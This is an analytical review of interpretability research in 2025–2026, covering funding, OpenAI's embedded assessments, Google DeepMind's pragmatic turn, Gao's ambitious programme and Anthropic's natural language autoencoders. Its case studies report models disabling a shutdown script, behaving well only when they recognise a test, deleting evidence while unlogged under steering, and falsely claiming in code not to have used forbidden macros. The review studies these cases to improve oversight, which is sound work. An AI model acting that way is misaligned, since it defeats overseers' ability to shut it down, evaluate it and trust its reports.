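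The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private backers, including Anthropic. The project aimed to make progress on keeping advanced AI under control, and applicants could propose research in many subjects, including interpretability, game theory and computational complexity. Interpretability researchers therefore had to compete with people who took quite different approaches to the problem.

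In February 2025, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, offering about $40 million. Several areas concerned model internals, including their practical uses, activation monitoring and interpretability benchmarks. In the foundation's 2021 request, Olah had asked for methods that turn weights into understandable algorithms. The 2025 request still included basic questions, such as how models represent features, but gave more space to uses and tests. Google DeepMind's announcement of its retreat from sparse autoencoders can't have caused this change, because it came after the request. The foundation and Google DeepMind's researchers were probably responding to the same disappointing results.

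None of these sums is a total for interpretability. The British and philanthropic programmes covered all of alignment or safety, and funding announcements give the amount available, not what researchers did with it. As with DARPA's programme, comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would better show how the funding influenced research.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its models from inside the company.

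| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and the systems that watch for it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

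Only Goodfire's assessment is mainly about interpretability. The others rely more on behaviour, training records and the reasoning that models write before they answer. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the extra help on interpretability, but an assessor who helps to debug a training run does a different job from an independent inspector. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is also one of Goodfire's investors.

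Transluce, a nonprofit, published its conditions in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report. Transluce says its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

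Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds evidence, readers should at least learn that some is missing.

Critics told NPR that the arrangement fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks conversations matter because employees can alert assessors to things they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak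 to more employees.

### Who can study which model

These agreements show that outsiders need more than a model's weights to study some questions. Weights are enough for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, but finding out when a model began to cheat requires copies saved during training, and finding out why may require the training data. OpenAI's assessors can receive the weights, saved copies and training data within their agreed scope, but most academics don't receive any of these for the leading commercial models.

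Company staff can therefore study problems that may appear only in the largest models or during the newest kinds of training. They can also test an interpretability tool in a training run, and success there would be better evidence of practical value than any result on GPT-2. But outsiders have to take much of the result on trust, as they did with Anthropic's features in Claude.

Researchers outside the major AI labs can also study large models. In February 2026 Goodfire described how it records activations from a model with a trillion parameters, and the National Deep Inference Fabric gives academics access to large open models without their having to pay for the hardware. For some questions, an open model is better than a stronger closed one. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training data and code for its models as well as the weights. Ai2 reports that Goodfire used them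 to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes, which it could not have done with the weights alone.

Access to frontier models may influence academic research more strongly than calls for papers do, because a professor can ignore a call but can't study why a frontier model deceives its users without access to that model. Without it, the professor can study a similar fault in an open model, negotiate an agreement that lets the company limit what is published, or take a job at the company. Studying an open model keeps the work public, but the explanation may not apply to the frontier model.

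## 2025–2026: The dispute over understanding, demonstrations and practical gains

At the end of 2025, researchers with access to frontier models argued publicly about what to study in them. In early December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urged colleagues to choose safety problems and use whatever methods solved them. Within a week, Leo Gao of OpenAI posted a defence of trying to understand models fully.

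Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had said in a July interview with Robert Wiblin that he no longer saw a way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before companies deploy very powerful ones. He once gave interpretability a "low chance of incredibly big deal", but now gave it a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Goals, proxy tasks and two-week limits

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for humanity. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, so the team recommends working in steps:

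1. Choose a larger goal, or "North Star", that would make powerful AI safer. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when somebody tests them.
2. Find a proxy task, a concrete problem on today's models with a checkable result. Here it could be to take a model that already behaves differently in tests and remove the difference.
3. Try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, training a probe or adding a steering vector. Develop a new method only if these fail.
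4. Set a time limit on open exploration. The team aims for two weeks. After that, a researcher should find a proxy task that confirms the discovery, extend the limit once, or drop the idea.

A proxy task can test an explanation as well as a tool. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised at MATS, compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two differed most at the start of sentences where the reasoning model backtracks, such as those beginning "Wait". The students guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at timing it. They therefore had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports their guess.

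The team prefers simple methods, and it investigated one case of apparent shutdown resistance without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, and they ended the project there. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

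Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for the change. Unlike earlier models, current ones show behaviour worth studying, such as deception and cheating on tasks. Full reverse engineering had also disappointed the team, whose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than simpler methods on several tasks. The team also considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour research that would be useful by then.

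The team thinks that one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical task than on reverse engineering, though it does not ask everyone to stop reverse engineering. It reasons that researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work and so probably do too much of it. This is an impression, and the team admits it is hard to tell how many people are really attempting full reverse engineering.

### When Claude stopped recognising a test

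The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic put the model in invented situations where it could misbehave. The model never misbehaved in the main set of scenarios, but it usually remarked that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test could behave worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how Jack Lindsey's team investigated. One method started from a pair of prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other:

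*v* = *h*(fictional) − *h*(real)

During a test, the researchers steered the model away from *v* at every token, which should make it treat the situation as more real. They tried four such vectors and ten SAE features that seemed related to fiction or testing.

| Scenarios | Remarked on a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
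| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that had been sharing its company's confidential techniques with students and could delete the evidence while nobody was logging its actions. It normally refused, but with a vector subtracted, it finished its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

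As a control, the experiment used ten random SAE features of the same strength. These reduced the remarks about testing by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour, so the result was not just an effect of disturbing the model. It is fair evidence that Claude behaved well in some scenarios partly because it recognised a test.

It is much weaker evidence for a misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent. That figure was the highest among fourteen vectors, most of which gave between 0 and 5 per cent, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The researchers had also adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The original zero is also uncertain, because a model that misbehaved in 3 per cent of such scenarios would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 of them.

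Steering may also have changed more than the model's belief about being in a test. Anthropic could not rule out that a vector also contained something about ethical behaviour or slightly damaged the model's reasoning. When Claude deleted the files, it did so without discussing the decision, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave. The main scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so the unsteered model may have learned how to behave in that kind of scenario specifically.

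Google DeepMind writes that steering revealed that Claude "did in fact show 'misalignment'" about 8 per cent of the time. I think this claims too much, because the experiment showed that the test was unreliable but did not measure how Claude would behave in real use. Anthropic took its results as a sign that the model had also genuinely improved, since even with steering it behaved no worse than its predecessor.

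Researchers can check steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a MATS project that trained models to act differently when they detect an evaluation. If steering such a model restores the behaviour it was trained to show outside evaluations, researchers have better reason to trust steering on Claude.

The example is also a less clear win for simple methods than its admirers suggest. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, told an audience that near-complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing here and that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's had worked. But Anthropic's researchers had used an SAE to find that features for fake and fictional content became more active in these tests during training. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, a vector from one SAE feature and a vector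 from one prompt pair each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers also scaled the two kinds of vector differently, so the results are not a fair comparison.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at every step and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. This fuller view matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is trustworthy or that it is only pretending to be.

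He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works cannot tell when it will stop working. Understanding the mechanism gives researchers a better chance of predicting which changes will make the fix fail. Google DeepMind accepts that some basic findings have lasted, and cites superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant across several types of model. But it doubts that researchers can tell in advance which findings will carry over.

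Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, and suggests two strict tests:

- Researchers describe when a feature is active, calculate its activations from the description alone, and put those in place of the real ones. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.
- Researchers apply causal scrubbing, the method from Redwood Research that swaps activations an account treats as interchangeable, or a stricter successor to it. Again the model's performance should not suffer.

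Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of the test. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and he sees progress as moving gradually to stronger ones. But a student who spends a year explaining a behaviour under a stricter test may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than one from an earlier paper, so researchers have little incentive to write that paper. Gao thinks the field should value rigour more to fix this, but he does not say which reviewers or employers would have to change, or how.

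As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out other parts of the model. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can often understand fully in a day.

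They did this by training new models in which most weights are zero, so that each part is connected to few others. They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text. Earlier researchers had averaged over sentences from the task itself. That test is easier to pass because the average still contains whatever the sentences have in common, such as the presence of two names.

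The comparison is encouraging, but Gao acknowledges that it is not like for like. The 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while his group built models to be easy to interpret. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models, and hopes that it could eventually produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which is tiny by current standards.

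One commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible in principle, because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to one question does not solve the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. In practice, some parts of a model compensate when researchers remove others, which makes experiments misleading. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious if Gao would settle for partial but well-supported explanations.

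The objection is strong against a literal reading of "fully understand". It is weaker against Gao's research plan, since a stricter test of a partial explanation would still be useful, and the commenter wanted most of this work to continue. Another reader gave a better reason for the work, which is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade the detector, whereas someone who understands the cause of a problem might be able to correct it directly.

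### Exploring first

Jack Lindsey's approach fits neither programme neatly, even though Google DeepMind uses his team's work as its main example. According to Google DeepMind, his team of five picks an interesting question, tries many tools and follows its curiosity until it finds an explanation. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

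The steering experiment on Claude began this way, when somebody wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. A fixed proxy task might have spoiled the experiment. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so researchers aiming only to eliminate those remarks could have stopped too early. Aiming to maximise misbehaviour would have been worse, because they wanted to measure how much the model misbehaved.

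Christina Lu's project with Lindsey at MATS began with an even vaguer question, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The group tried things for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. Only after this did the group have a practical question, whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before it reached that question.

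Google DeepMind answers that Lindsey's team can break the rules because it has unusually good judgement and is often among the first to examine a new frontier model, where there is a lot left to discover. A doctoral student working on a much-studied open model is less likely to succeed that way. If this is right, the best way to do research depends partly on where the researcher works.

David Bau made a broader case for curiosity that month at the NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares current researchers to the glassmakers of Venice, who were making spectacles by 1600. Galileo used Venetian glass to improve the telescope, and the city's senators doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. He then turned it from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to find out what thinking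 is, because they can take an AI system apart and inspect every calculation.

A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had spent years on the scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is closer to Lindsey's practice, in which researchers choose their subject carefully even if they can't predict the result. But because Galileo succeeded, his story is no evidence of how many curious people spent years studying things that weren't important.

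### The sceptics

In August 2025 Christopher Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of AxBench, reviewed the criticisms of interpretability he heard most often for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) rejects most of them. Some people think neural networks are too complex to explain, and Potts replies that biologists study systems that nobody designed and are not discouraged. Others say that interpretability has never improved a model, and he cites as counterexamples Zeiler and Fergus's work on AlexNet and newer types of language model that drew on the discovery of induction heads.

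Another criticism draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human expertise. Potts answers that analysis can help simple methods scale. For example, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found schemes that let models handle much longer texts, which more computing power alone would not have achieved.

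He found it much harder to answer the criticism that interpretability had not made AI safer. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, made it flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or got a warning from the model's activations.

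The GPT-4o case is a useful example because interpretability researchers did not choose it, but it is only one case. Potts also makes it harder to judge, because he counts informal analysis as interpretability when he defends the field's record on improving models, but not in this case, where informal analysis found the cause. Counting informal analysis would make the case a modest success, while leaving it out would also exclude much of the earlier record.

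Potts would rely on large teams trying to make a model misbehave if his livelihood depended on judging its risks, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. He also advises the field to strengthen its theory, study things people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety". NLP researchers surveyed in 2024 also valued interpretability for purposes such as studying bias and reasoning. Potts's advice conflicts with Google DeepMind's approach of starting every project from the safety of future AI. A field with several purposes would depend less on safety funders and be damaged less by one failed promise.

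Some critics thought the ambitious programme should never have become so popular. One of them, apparently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He noted that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in machine-learning safety. He also linked to a 2025 article he wrote with Laura Hiscott, whose title calls mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest.

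The 2021 list shows that Hendrycks already had his doubts then. He attributes the field's popularity to a culture of "genius worship" in the AI safety community, particularly towards Chris Olah, whom he describes as a close friend of its inner circle. That explanation is harder to check. Funders did take their agenda from Olah in 2021, but his ideas also attracted people who could read his papers and try the methods themselves. The new programme does not entirely vindicate Hendrycks either, because it still relies on probes and steering vectors.

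### How each side would know it was wrong

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without making progress on the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model's reasoning includes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on today's examples but miss a model that plans its lies more carefully. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a task might be misleading, and to replace it if it no longer tracks the goal. It sets a deadline for curiosity-driven work but not for this check.

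The problem may grow as models improve. Researchers can often extract a secret by starting the model's answer for it, for example with "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. One commenter expected this to work less well on more capable models, which may recognise the trick. They proposed training current models to expect it, to see which methods still worked. Google DeepMind prefers to study problems that arise on their own, because a fault trained into a model may be unrealistic.

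Gao's programme has a different weakness. A score of zero on the strictest test prevents anyone from claiming success, but it doesn't show whether researchers are slowly getting closer or have no chance. They can also respond to every failure by moving to a smaller model, and one reader did propose starting again with single-layer models. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but doesn't name a result that would convince him of this. His hope for an interpretable GPT-1 could serve as such a test if he set a deadline for it.

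Demonstrations can mislead because an impressive result often has more than one explanation. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda discusses a 2022 paper in which Bau's group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so it had done more than memorise a sentence. The researchers seemed to have replaced the fact.

Later experiments suggested that the edit had added a very strong new association and left the old one in place. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could also answer Rome. Nanda still admires the paper, and its evidence that models use a stored fact in many different answers still stands. In practice, however, a developer who has only overridden a dangerous fact may think they have removed it. The question about Obama was a better test than more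 questions about Paris, because the two explanations, replacement and addition, predicted different answers to it.

### What reached the model reports

A commenter on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted 26 pages on the model's internals in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. Those pages were part of the alignment section, and every other section was shorter than 26 pages. Anthropic recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety checks before release.

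In 2026 it used a new method in such checks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, such as SAEs, produced results that "don't speak for themselves" and needed expert interpretation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary English instead. It uses two copies of the model under study. One reads an activation and writes a short text about it, and the other tries to recreate the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The score is

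variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

so that 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores of 0.6 to 0.8. The two copies could in theory have invented a private code. But the researchers first trained them on readable summaries, and paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

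The method helped to find a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that slight hints had led the model to treat the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The case has a real fault, a cause and independent confirmation, which is the kind of success Potts had found lacking in the GPT-4o case.

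During checks, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written answer never mentioned this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the problem of models that recognise tests. They read descriptions at 50 points in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they counted more than 5 per cent of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said openly that it suspected a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, by Dubach, gives the figure for one coding benchmark as 26 per cent of problems. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

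These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model believed anything. In tests of whether Claude would use blackmail, the method found fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own words contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also detect unspoken suspicion.

They then ran a harder version of the auditing game, in which an AI agent investigates a model with a hidden goal. Google DeepMind had noticed that investigators in the original game could search the training data, including the documents used to plant the goal, so some had won with what was essentially a clever text search. In the new version, some agents had no access to the training data, and the researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the planted documents. The NLA started as a copy of the model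 under investigation, however, so it inherited some implicit knowledge of those documents. Agents with an NLA could still find the root cause, while an SAE did not reliably help. This shows how researchers can repair a proxy task once they notice its flaw. But when agents could search only the collection that contained the planted documents, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing, which supports trying simple methods first.

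NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable, especially if they recurred over several tokens. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that NLAs provide little understanding, because they do not reveal which part of an activation led to a description, and that they are a poor safety monitor, because they may report thoughts that the model never had. More generally, Yogesh fears that researchers who pursue both understanding and practical gains will end up counting only the gains, because those are easier to see.

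The criticism of NLAs as explanations is right. Using an NLA as a monitor without checking its descriptions would also be dangerous, and Dubach warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader. But in the Russian case, the description was only a lead, and the evidence came from the training data.

NLAs fit neither side's position well. They are trained to minimise reconstruction error, the measure that Google DeepMind regretted pursuing with SAEs, rather than to perform a practical task. They also do not explain a mechanism, so they are far from what Gao wants. Tools from the ambitious tradition still helped in the same checks. Opus 4.6 once ignored a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer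 beforehand. Researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which traces how SAE features influence each other and the answer. Gao considers this method a less rigorous form of ambitious interpretability.

By mid-2026, exploratory work checked against practical tests had found more faults before release than attempts at complete explanation had. The published cases come from one company, which had privileged access to its own models and chose which cases to report. They don't show whether ordinary debugging would have found the malformed training data just as quickly. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also posted a series of informal research updates and, in June 2026, a paper from a collaboration with another group. Gao's sparse models were not meant to help with a release in 2026, so their absence from these reports is weak evidence about whether his longer-term approach will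 succeed.
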